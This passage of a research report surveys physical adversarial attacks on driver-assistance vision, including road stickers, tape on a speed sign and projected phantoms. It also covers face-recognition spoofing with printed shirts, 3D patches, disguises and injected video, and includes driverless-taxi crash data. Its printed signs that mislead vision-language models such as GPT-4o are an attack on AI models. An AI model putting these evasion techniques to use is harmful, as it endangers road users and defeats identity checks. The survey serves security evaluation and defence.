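Earlier tests on commercial cars involved fewer vehicles but came closer to showing physical danger. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes using stickers on a road to make a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane while it was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the researchers had root access to the Autopilot computer, meaning full control of its software. They therefore knew much more about the system than the attackers in Wang et al.'s test did.

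The team found it harder to hide a lane from Autopilot than to make it detect a false one. Leftlane News reported in *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* that the team concluded Autopilot's lane recognition "has good robustness" to damaged markings, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines. But a system that accepts faint evidence of a line is also more likely to detect a line that isn't there, and three small stickers were enough to cause this. Business Insider quotes the team's suggestion that a car should ignore a lane identified as leading into oncoming traffic. This would use the car's information about the road to correct its vision, without having to make the vision itself robust.

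Tesla replied that the result was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post. In another part of the research, the team had taken over the car's computer and steered it with a gamepad. Tesla said that it had already fixed the main vulnerability with software updates, but did not mention a fix for the lane stickers.

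Tesla's argument holds only if the driver has enough time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato et al. in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems steer out of the lane before a driver could react. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it crosses the line in less than two seconds.

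The Tencent team also made Autopilot turn on the windscreen wipers in dry weather by showing it an adversarial image. Tesla pointed out that the image had been on a television directly in front of the windscreen, a setup drivers would not encounter. That objection is convincing, but it applies less well to stickers on a road, which anyone could put down.

### A strip of tape on a speed limit sign

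In February 2020, the security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of work on traffic signs. Its researchers designed stickers that made their own webcam-based classifier misread a 35 mph sign. They then tested the altered sign on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras came from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. The attack also worked on the Teslas almost immediately, and the camera read the limit as 85 mph.

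The researchers then removed stickers to see how few they needed. A single strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long was enough if it extended the middle bar of the 3. The attack on the actual product was therefore simpler than the one on the webcam, which needed four stickers. Wang et al.'s black-box attackers did not use this kind of trial and error.

When the driver double-tapped the lever that engaged cruise control, the car could adopt the misread speed limit as its target speed. In the test, the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph, and the researcher driving it braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee described its work as "highly academic" and did not regard the attack as a serious risk to motorists.

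According to Beene's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020), Mobileye said that such a change could also fool human drivers and that the camera was designed to assist a driver, not to support autonomous driving. The first point has some merit, since the tape makes a 3 look more like an 8. However, McAfee said that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. A driver on an ordinary 35 mph road would also have good reason to doubt an 85 mph limit. Mobileye added that autonomous vehicles would supplement cameras with other information, such as maps compiled from many cars. A map that gave the correct limit could expose this error.

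McAfee had informed Tesla and Mobileye more than four months before publication. Both thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Tesla did not answer Beene's questions. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such signs. McAfee could not fool the latest camera in a 2020 vehicle, but it described this testing as very limited.

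### Projected signs and pedestrians

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used ordinary pictures of people, cars and signs, which they call phantoms because the pictures have no depth. They needed no optimised pattern or knowledge of the car's software. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, a Tesla Model X braked for it. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. They also got the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver but doesn't control the car, to report false signs.

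A stop sign that appeared for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye device, according to *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Cyber@BGU, the researchers' university group. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 6 metres in 0.42 seconds. The researchers also wrote a program to find the parts of an advertisement where a viewer was least likely to notice the sign. They used a television-sized screen on a small road, so the test did not show how well the attack would work on a large motorway billboard.

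In another experiment, a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building, and a Mobileye device in a Renault indicated to the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. Ars Technica reported in *Signs from above* that the device ignored signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs of the wrong colour or size. Mobileye executives told the outlet that this was neither a vulnerability nor a flaw, because the system had detected an image of a street sign and accepted it. They also argued that such recognition would be good enough for partly automated cars, which could check signs against other information such as GPS.

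This dispute is about what the system should be required to do. If it only has to recognise pictures of signs, it worked correctly. But a driver wants to know the legal speed limit, which a projection on a building doesn't change.

Nassi and colleagues suspect that the Tesla braked because it treated an object as real even when its radar and ultrasonic sensors did not confirm it, on the principle of "better safe than sorry". Nassi told WIRED that a car that ignored everything only its camera detected would probably have some accidents. The team instead trained four small networks to assess a detected object's light, context, surface and depth, and combined their outputs. In the team's tests, the combined system had a true positive rate of 99.4 percent and no false positives, although Nassi conceded that it was not perfect.

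Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, argued that these attacks would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars because their lidar would not register a picture as an object. Miller had an interest in this conclusion, and the researchers did not test such cars. His argument is still strong for a projected pedestrian, because lidar would detect only flat road where the person seemed to stand. It is weaker for a sign on a billboard, because lidar is little help in reading signs.

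Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was intended only for "a fully attentive driver" with hands on the wheel. Mirsky replied that people using it do not keep their full attention on the road. Tesla's answer makes safety depend on drivers trusting Autopilot less than they might after seeing how it usually performs.

### Current software and driverless taxis

The Tesla tests used cars, computers and software from 2020 or earlier. Driver-assistance software has changed a great deal since then, so those tests can't show whether a current Tesla would make the same mistakes. New attacks keep appearing, but few researchers test them on commercial cars.

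*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack on sign recognition that uses light people can't see. The researchers reported it to Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, and to the camera-sensor makers Sony and OnSemi. They had tested only open-source models, so their reports are not evidence that any of these companies' products is vulnerable.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a more ambitious attack, in which a car drives ahead of the victim's car and displays patterns that steer it, turn by turn, to a destination the attacker chooses. The attacking car obeys traffic lights and stop signs, and adjusts its pattern and position as the victim's car responds. The attack worked on 34 of 39 pairs of routes in simulation. The physical test used a DonkeyCar, a small model car, so it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a full-sized car with several kinds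 of sensor.

UC Santa Cruz announced an 81.8 percent success rate "on driverless cars" for printed signs whose wording misleads AI models that interpret both images and text. None of the tests involved a car on sale. The driving tests used photographs of real roads and a small robotic car in the corridors of a university building, and the models included GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The result is a warning to any manufacturer that plans to let such a model make driving decisions, but it doesn't measure the risk in today's traffic.

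As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of an adversarial sign on a commercial driverless taxi. This is a serious gap, because carmakers usually reply to such attacks that the driver can take over, and these taxis have no driver. The operator would have to rely on maps, other sensors and remote staff to catch the error, and outsiders have no public results to judge how well these would work.

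Traffic cones are an easier way to stop a driverless taxi. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man in Denver has been trapping cars from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, by pulling in front of them and placing cones around them. The cars treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter. The cones are real and the cars recognise them correctly, so this is not an adversarial example. More robust vision would not help, and neither would a second sensor, which would only confirm that the cones were there.

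## Attacks tested on face recognition products

NIST tests hundreds of face recognition algorithms on the same undisclosed photographs and publishes the results, so outsiders know more about how accurate these products are than about how accurate self-driving cars are. They know much less about how well face recognition products resist fakes. Published tests suggest that a matcher can be extremely accurate on ordinary photographs and still accept a printed copy of someone's face. Stopping such fakes then depends on separate checks, which the accuracy rankings don't cover.

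### Accuracy when nobody is cheating

Developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to NIST's one-to-one test. In the March 2026 results covered in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs rejected 1.08 percent of pairs of photos of the same person, at a threshold that accepts one in a million pairs of photos of different people. With photographs of that quality, an airport using this algorithm would turn away about one honest traveller in 93, while one using a leading algorithm would turn away fewer.

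In the one-to-many test, NIST counts a search as a miss if the person is in the database but isn't returned with a score at or above the threshold. The ranking compares miss rates with false alarms fixed at three per 1,000 searches for people not in the database (Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*). The Japanese company NEC had the best result for 12 million mugshots in April 2025, with an error rate of 0.07 percent (Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*). This is a large improvement on the 5.8 percent Jain and colleagues reported for older algorithms, although Jain's limit on false alarms was three times stricter. At NIST's false alarm rate, a police force that searched for 10,000 people not in the database would still get about 30 false alarms.

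Vendors use these rankings to argue that their products deserve trust. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest one-to-many round under a headline about "Leadership in Trusted Biometrics". But the ranking measures only recognition, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the product would detect a mask. NIST tests attack detection in a separate programme, which NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes as covering image analysis.

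The best figures also depend on good photographs. NIST cautioned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NEC system correctly identified 89 percent of the people in a police test on London streets in 2022, in good light. The miss rate of 11 percent was more than 150 times NEC's later figure for mugshots. The software had improved in between, but much of the gap probably arises because people walking past a camera are harder to identify than people in posed photographs.

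In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with later photographs. Current algorithms returned the right portrait first even for a 2014 picture that showed him in full profile, but they failed on some very poor images. They also make errors with children, injuries and long gaps between photographs.

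Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed matches. Grother shows that very low resolution can give two strangers a high similarity score, and that turning the head away from the camera raises both the false match rate and the false non-match rate. An operator who searches with a blurred picture may therefore get a high-scoring match to the wrong person.

The false match rate also varies between groups. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a single threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 1,550 pairs of men born in Ghana, about 15 times the rate for men born in Poland (about 1 in 24,000). Its developer, Innovatrics, is among those with the most accurate submissions, according to Biometric Update, so a highly ranked developer's algorithm can still have very different false match rates for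 different groups. A bank that sets one threshold for all its customers would give some of them much weaker protection than others, even against strangers who are not trying to deceive it.

### Why a false match rate cannot describe an impostor

Apple says that Face ID has a false match rate of about one in a million, and warns that the rate is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. The one-in-a-million figure applies even less to an impostor, who chooses a fake that will produce a high match score.

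A face matcher compares faces and cannot detect whether a face belongs to a living person at the camera. A good photograph of the target shows the target's face, so a matcher that gives it a high score is working as trained. The false match rate covers only strangers who are not trying to impersonate anyone, so it can be one in a million even when a good fake succeeds almost every time.

Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) measured this gap in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*. They printed 100 computer-generated faces on T-shirts, photographed eight people wearing them in various poses, and tested the printed faces on one open-source and one commercial matcher. They compared each face either with the exact picture on the shirt, which an attacker might obtain from a stolen passport, or with different pictures of the same generated person. The tests did not include a liveness check.

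| Matcher | Strangers accepted | Printed faces accepted, same picture | Printed faces accepted, different picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | 1% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-source | 0.1% | 98.9% | 92.7% |
| Commercial | 1% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Commercial | 0.1% | 99.6% | 96.7% |

Tightening the threshold to make the false match rate ten times lower barely changed how often the printed faces succeeded. Even the lowest success rate in the table is more than 900 times the corresponding false match rate.

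A stricter threshold can help against a less accurate fake. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of two commercial matchers against custom silicone masks of eight people. The matchers accepted up to 28.2 percent of the mask attacks at a false acceptance rate of 0.1 percent, but stopped them at 0.01 percent. The masks presumably resembled their targets less closely than a photograph would. Eight people are too few to show that the same threshold would stop a better mask.

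More accurate matchers may be easier to fool with a good fake. In earlier tests with photographs and replayed videos, summarised in the 2022 T-shirt study, an older algorithm accepted 36.1 percent of the attacks and the neural network FaceNet accepted 99.8 percent. The older algorithm accepted fewer attacks only because it often failed to recognise faces, including genuine users' faces. An organisation that replaces an old matcher with a more accurate one may therefore make impersonation easier unless it also has good attack detection.

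### How testers count successful fakes

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, keeps the errors of the attack detector apart from those of the whole system. Its main measures are:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Share of attacks that the detector passes as genuine |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks |
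| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Share of impersonation attempts that the whole system accepts as the target |

The 2022 T-shirt study reports the last measure under an earlier name, the impostor attack presentation match rate. The researchers tested only the matcher, so their 92.7 percent is the rate an attacker could achieve if the system had no other checks.

If a fake gets past the detector with probability a, and the matcher then accepts it with probability m, the whole system accepts it with probability

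IAPAR = a × m

When m is 0.99, as it was for some of the printed faces, almost all the protection comes from the detector. A detector that misses 5 percent of these fakes leaves the attacker with a 4.95 percent chance of success, and one that misses half leaves a 49.5 percent chance.

Testers should report the acceptance rate separately for each type of fake. If a product rejects every photograph but accepts 40 percent of masks, its average acceptance rate is 20 percent in a test with equal numbers of each. This average is not the rate for either type of fake, and an attacker who knows the weakness will use a mask.

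Repeated attempts matter too. Suppose that a system accepts a given fake 7 percent of the time and allows five tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.07)⁵ = 30.4%

After ten tries, the chance of success is 51.6 percent. A false match rate of one in a million doesn't change either figure. To keep that chance below 1 percent over five tries, the system would have to accept the fake no more than about 0.2 percent of the time.

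Real attempts may not be independent. If 7 of every 100 copies of the fake always work and the other 93 never do, trying the same copy five times still gives a 7 percent chance of success. An attacker who changes the angle or the light between attempts will probably have a better chance. The limit on retries therefore affects security as much as the detector does, and a buyer who doesn't know the limit can learn little from a vendor's acceptance rate.

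A small test can't show that a product accepts fakes only very rarely. If testers try a fake 50 times and it never works, the true acceptance rate could still be nearly 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes five independent tries might have about a one in four chance of getting in at least once.

### A printed patch against phones and access gates

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, tested face matching and attack detection on complete products. They 3D-printed coloured patches that covered part of the wearer's face and made the wearer resemble a chosen victim to the software. They did not know how the products worked internally, so they designed the patches on public face models and relied on the attack also working on the products.

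Earlier attackers mostly used flat patterns. Yang and colleagues instead had their program search among realistic face shapes and colours, which made the patches work better against systems other than the one used to design them. On altered photographs of 400 pairs of people, patches over the eyes and nose fooled one commercial recognition service in 87 to 89 percent of cases, depending on which public model was used to design them. The better of two flat-pattern methods succeeded in 36 to 43 percent.

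They then printed patches for 50 pairs of attacker and victim and tried them on real products.

| Product | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent | 50 each | Average similarity to the victim rose from 9–24% to 75–84% |
| Four commercial anti-spoofing services | 50 each | 46, 48, 41 and 48 passed as genuine |
| First device | 50 | 23 accepted as the victim |
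| Other three devices | 10 each | 6, 7 and 3 accepted as the victim |

Yang and colleagues tested two phones with colour and depth cameras and two access control systems that also had infrared cameras. They did not name the manufacturers or say which results came from phones. On the first device, 33 of the 50 attackers matched their victims, and attack detection then stopped 10 of those 33. The patch fooled the matcher less often than the T-shirts did, presumably because the patch only made the wearer resemble the victim, while the shirt showed the target's whole face.

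Extra cameras did not reliably stop the attack. A flat photograph looks flat to a depth camera and often looks wrong in infrared, but the patch had the shape of a face, and a living person was wearing it. There were too few attempts to rank the devices, because three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

Manufacturers have had more than three years to improve their products since then, so the test doesn't show how safe a current phone is. The attack also needed a separate patch for each pair of attacker and victim. Making one might be worthwhile for someone who wants to get into a particular building, but attacking thousands of bank accounts this way would be slow.

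Some fakes need much less preparation. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used printed portraits under coloured light. The portraits fooled an anti-spoofing model more than 96 percent of the time. In 88 percent of attempts, they passed a sequence of anti-spoofing, image quality and matching checks. The matcher rejected hardly any of the portraits that had passed the first two checks.

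Cao and colleagues also surveyed people in the industry, who saw cheap, visible attacks as a greater threat to commercial systems than subtle ones that take expertise to design. This seems right for an unattended door, where nobody would notice someone holding up a photograph.

### Disguises against live recognition

Petrelli and colleagues tested evasion instead of impersonation. They asked product designers for ways to avoid recognition, without telling them how the software worked. They then turned the ideas into seven wearable disguises, including safety goggles, patterned fabric snoods that cover the face, and hats and glasses with lights.

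In the main experiment, 39 people walked toward a camera placed as if at an access gate, first without a disguise and then in each disguise. They wore the three lit disguises twice, with the lights on and off, which made 11 conditions and 429 video clips. The researchers had promised participants that images of their faces would stay on a local computer, so they used only open-source software, and the results do not cover commercial products.

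The table shows the share of people that the best software configuration recognised for each disguise. The figure before each arrow is for software available in December 2022, and the figure after it is for newer models tested on the same videos in January 2024.

| Disguise | White participants (22) | Brown participants (9) | Black participants (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 100% | 89% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
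| Goggles | 40% → 68% | 44% → 89% | 43% → 38% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% → 95% | 56% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% → 90% | 33% → 89% | 25% → 50% |
| Snood with lines | 18% → 76% | 33% → 100% | 25% → 62% |

The newer models recovered much of the loss within about a year. A disguise that works today may therefore later fail against better software, even on video recorded today. This matters to protesters worried about future searches of old footage.

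The figures overstate how well recognition would work for an operator, because the researchers chose the best configuration separately for each disguise. An operator has to choose one configuration in advance, and several recognised nobody in a snood. The table also can't show reliably which group the disguises protect best, because the groups are small. One person changes the result for black participants by about 12 percentage points.

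Camera position also made a large difference. In a smaller trial with 14 people, the same software recognised everyone at the gate when they wore no disguise, but did much worse with cameras mounted high in a hall and above a corridor door. The angle of a surveillance camera and the lighting may considerably help someone trying to avoid being recognised.

In the team's early trials, masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible failed to prevent recognition. This fits the fabric-mask experiment by Zolfi and colleagues, in which the printed pattern, rather than the mask itself, must have been the main reason recognition failed. Covering the eyes and nose can prevent recognition without any optimisation, but it is harder to do without attracting attention.

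Evasion can harm other people, because when the older software failed to recognize a disguised participant, it often returned another participant instead of no match. It misidentified white participants as one particular man about 950 times across the tests, up from 55 when they wore no disguise. The database held only 39 people, and a strict threshold would prevent some of these errors. Even so, a police force that treats any match as good evidence could investigate someone only because the software mistakes other people for them.

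### What liveness detection looks for and misses

Liveness detection is meant to verify that a real face is in front of the camera. An active check requires the user to act, for example by blinking or turning their head. A passive check, which Yang and colleagues call silent, examines the image without requiring any action. It may use skin texture, the wavy interference patterns that appear when a camera films a screen, or the depth and infrared reflection of a face.

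Each of these signs excludes only some fakes. Checking for blinking excludes a printed photograph but not a video, and checking for depth excludes a flat screen but not a mask. An active check, such as asking the person to turn their head, may add little protection against someone wearing a mask or a partial patch, because the wearer is alive and can do what is asked.

Another weakness of detectors that learn from examples is that they learn the flaws of the particular fakes their developers collected. The 2022 T-shirt study describes a detector that had an average error of 29.1 percent when its developers trained it on one collection of attacks and tested it on another, even though the two collections were related. Guessing would give an error of 50 percent.

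Ibsen and colleagues ran a similar test with the T-shirts, using two existing detectors trained on ten other types of attack and three new methods that did not need examples of attacks. The best method combined depth measurements with a search for unusual images. To stop 95 percent of the shirts, it had to reject 18.5 percent of genuine users, and the worst had to reject 72 percent. A bank would not accept either rate, so it would loosen the detector and let more fakes through.

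In the 2026 follow-up, Ibsen and colleagues took a much simpler approach. They noticed that most detectors examine only the cropped face, which removes the most obvious clue, that the face is on the person's chest. Their program finds the person in the full image and checks whether the lowest face is too far below the top of the body. It separated all 1,608 shirt attacks from all 152 genuine presentations.

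This is a good reason to give a detector the whole image, but the perfect score needs some caution because the researchers found the best threshold on the same images they used to report the result. The check also assumes that only one person is in view. Even with no errors in 152 genuine presentations, the true false rejection rate could still be about 2 percent. The check doesn't address a photograph or mask in front of the attacker's own face, so a product would need to use it alongside ordinary liveness detection.

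The shirts were also less dangerous than one would expect from the matching results alone. When a person wore one, face detectors found both the printed face and the real one, and a system that detects two faces can refuse to continue or call for staff. The attack became practical only when the wearer hid their real face, which an officer at a border gate would probably notice. European and German border authorities have still listed printed shirts as a possible threat, because they are cheap and easier to conceal than a mask.

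### Injected video and doctored reference photographs

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a presentation attack as something presented to the equipment that captures the biometric. This excludes injection attacks, which bypass the camera, so a vendor can report excellent results under the standard for a product that would accept injected video.

Liveness detection may fail here because the video wasn't made by filming a sheet of paper or a screen, so it lacks the usual flaws of paper texture or a screen pattern. If it is a recording of the real customer, it shows a face that was alive when filmed. With software that swaps faces in live video, an attacker can also follow an instruction to turn or blink.

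Injection-attack detection checks where the video came from. The app can look for software that imitates a camera, for signs that someone has tampered with the phone, and for a valid digital signature from the camera. It can also change the screen's colour unpredictably and check that the light on the face changes with it. But the attacker may own the phone that runs these checks and can try to falsify their results.

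These checks miss presentation attacks. If someone holds a mask in front of an untampered phone, the video really does come from the phone's camera, so every check of its origin should succeed. A remote identity service therefore needs both kinds of detection, and each needs its own test.

Neither liveness detection nor injection detection protects the photograph that the system uses for comparison. Grother describes morphing, in which software blends the faces of two people into a picture that resembles both. If a passport office accepts the picture from one of them, the other may be able to travel on the passport. At the border, a living person stands in front of a genuine camera, so both checks pass. The staff-photograph fraud that Huang et al. tested exploits the same weakness.

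Officials have two chances to catch a morph. The passport office can examine the picture alone, but detectors that do this generalise poorly to morphing methods they were not trained on. At the border, a system can compare the passport picture with a live photograph to check whether a second identity is mixed in. Grother considers this approach more likely to work on unfamiliar morphs. As with staff photographs, taking the picture in person is more reliable than detection.

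### Fingerprints and voices

A face is the easiest of the common biometrics to copy. Grother notes that attackers can find photographs on social media and company websites, or take one in public. Fingerprints are harder to obtain because an attacker needs a mark left on a surface, a sharp close-up photograph or access to a restricted database. Iris patterns are harder still, because reflections spoil ordinary photographs and brown eyes must be photographed in near-infrared light.

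Fingerprint searches are also very accurate. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* reported that an algorithm from Thales, a French technology company, failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.3 percent of searches with ten rolled fingerprints. But this result also measures accuracy without fakes, and a phone usually compares one finger, not ten. A fingerprint lock may be safer than a face lock against a stranger who has only a photograph of the owner, but less so against a housemate who can collect the owner's prints.

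Voices have much the same weakness as faces, because software can imitate a voice from a recording and people leave recordings in public videos and voicemail greetings. A telephone caller also controls the signal that reaches the bank, so playing synthetic speech is as easy as speaking. Adding a voice check to a face check gives a bank less extra protection than it might expect if an attacker can take both samples from the same online video.

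## What happens in use: crashes, fraud and mistaken arrests

Laboratory and product tests show only what an attacker could do. The best evidence of how often attacks happen comes from crash data, recalls and criminal cases. Driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers, and their known perception failures did not involve an attacker. As of December 2026, there seems to be no documented road crash caused by an adversarial example. Fraudsters have beaten face checks many times, though usually by much simpler methods than those researchers study.

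### How often driverless taxis crash

The largest set of crash data comes from Waymo, which compares its cars with human drivers and regularly updates the results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the main independent check and covers about 50 million of those miles, from 2021 to 2024. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

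| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| IIHS: serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| IIHS: nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

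The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Chance can't explain the gap, even with so few crashes, because a fleet that averaged more than about nine such crashes over that distance would be very unlikely to have only three.

Waymo's human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. The company gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used this method over 56.7 million miles. The independent study matters because most of this paper's authors also worked on the company's other safety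 papers.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. Federal rules made operators of driverless cars report even trivial contact, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They concluded that 78 percent were too minor for a police call. This judgement is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases as crashes that would have been reported, which made the driverless cars' record look worse rather than better.

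The two sources differ most on how often human drivers crash. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about 5.3 times Teoh and colleagues' figure of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.32), or about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.6. Much of that probably comes from geography, because Waymo's benchmark is weighted toward busy city streets, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark is reasonable for a taxi that works in the city centre, but the 90 percent reduction it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on it. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply a reduction of 76 percent.

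Another objection to the injury figures is that an empty taxi has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, and 81 percent of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars. The injury figures therefore somewhat overstate how safely the cars drive. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the airbag deployment rate fell by as much as the injury rate.

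The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Insurance data allow a slightly stricter comparison, with human drivers in recent car models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

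Some of the detailed results are still uncertain. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent above the human rate, but this was based on very few miles. Their estimate for crashes with cyclists was 19 percent above the human rate, but it came from only three crashes, and the data are compatible with anything from 62 percent fewer crashes to nearly four times as many. Waymo's newer data show 86 percent fewer crashes in which cyclists were injured.

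These results may not hold for other companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but no national rule requires companies to do so, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports to the federal government. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's, but the mix doesn't show how often a company's cars crash. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

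### Perception failures without an attacker

In the best-documented perception failure, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was walking a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

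The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings. But the software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it kept changing her label, for example from "vehicle" to "other". Each label came with different assumptions about how the object would move, so the software could not predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At about 40 mph (64 km/h), a car travels 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, slightly less than it needs to stop in an emergency.

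The car also had a human operator whose job was to brake in such a case, but according to Fortune (2019) she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and its test unit had no separate safety division. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety management. A perception error became fatal because the planner, the operator and the company all failed to catch it.

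Nobody had tried to deceive that car, but an attacker could cause a similar failure by making the system's label for a pedestrian unstable, without making the pedestrian invisible to it. A test that counted only missed detections would record no failure.

In a more recent investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is examining crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in glare and in airborne matter such as dust. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect that its view was impaired, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

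Tesla estimated that a later update to its warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles and was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla another request for information. These crashes fit the finding from physical attacks that a car is easiest to mislead when it depends on one type of sensor, since sunlight can blind a camera just as an attacker's lamp can.

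Waymo's cars have several types of sensor and still made perception errors in 2026. On 11 April, one drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five did the same. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It recalled the software on all 3,871 affected cars.

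These events do not appear in Waymo's crash comparison, because the comparison leaves out freeways and because driving into a closed lane is not a crash. It also leaves out many other dangerous errors that do not lead to a crash. A low crash rate is good evidence about crashes, but it can miss a dangerous fault that has not yet caused one.

In other official cases, the car seems to have detected the hazard but responded badly. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo cars have also stopped or slowed for school buses with flashing red lights and then passed them. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of those incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the software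 to prevent them. A detector that resisted every adversarial example would not have prevented the flood incident and might not have helped with the buses.

### What 275 million miles can show about deaths

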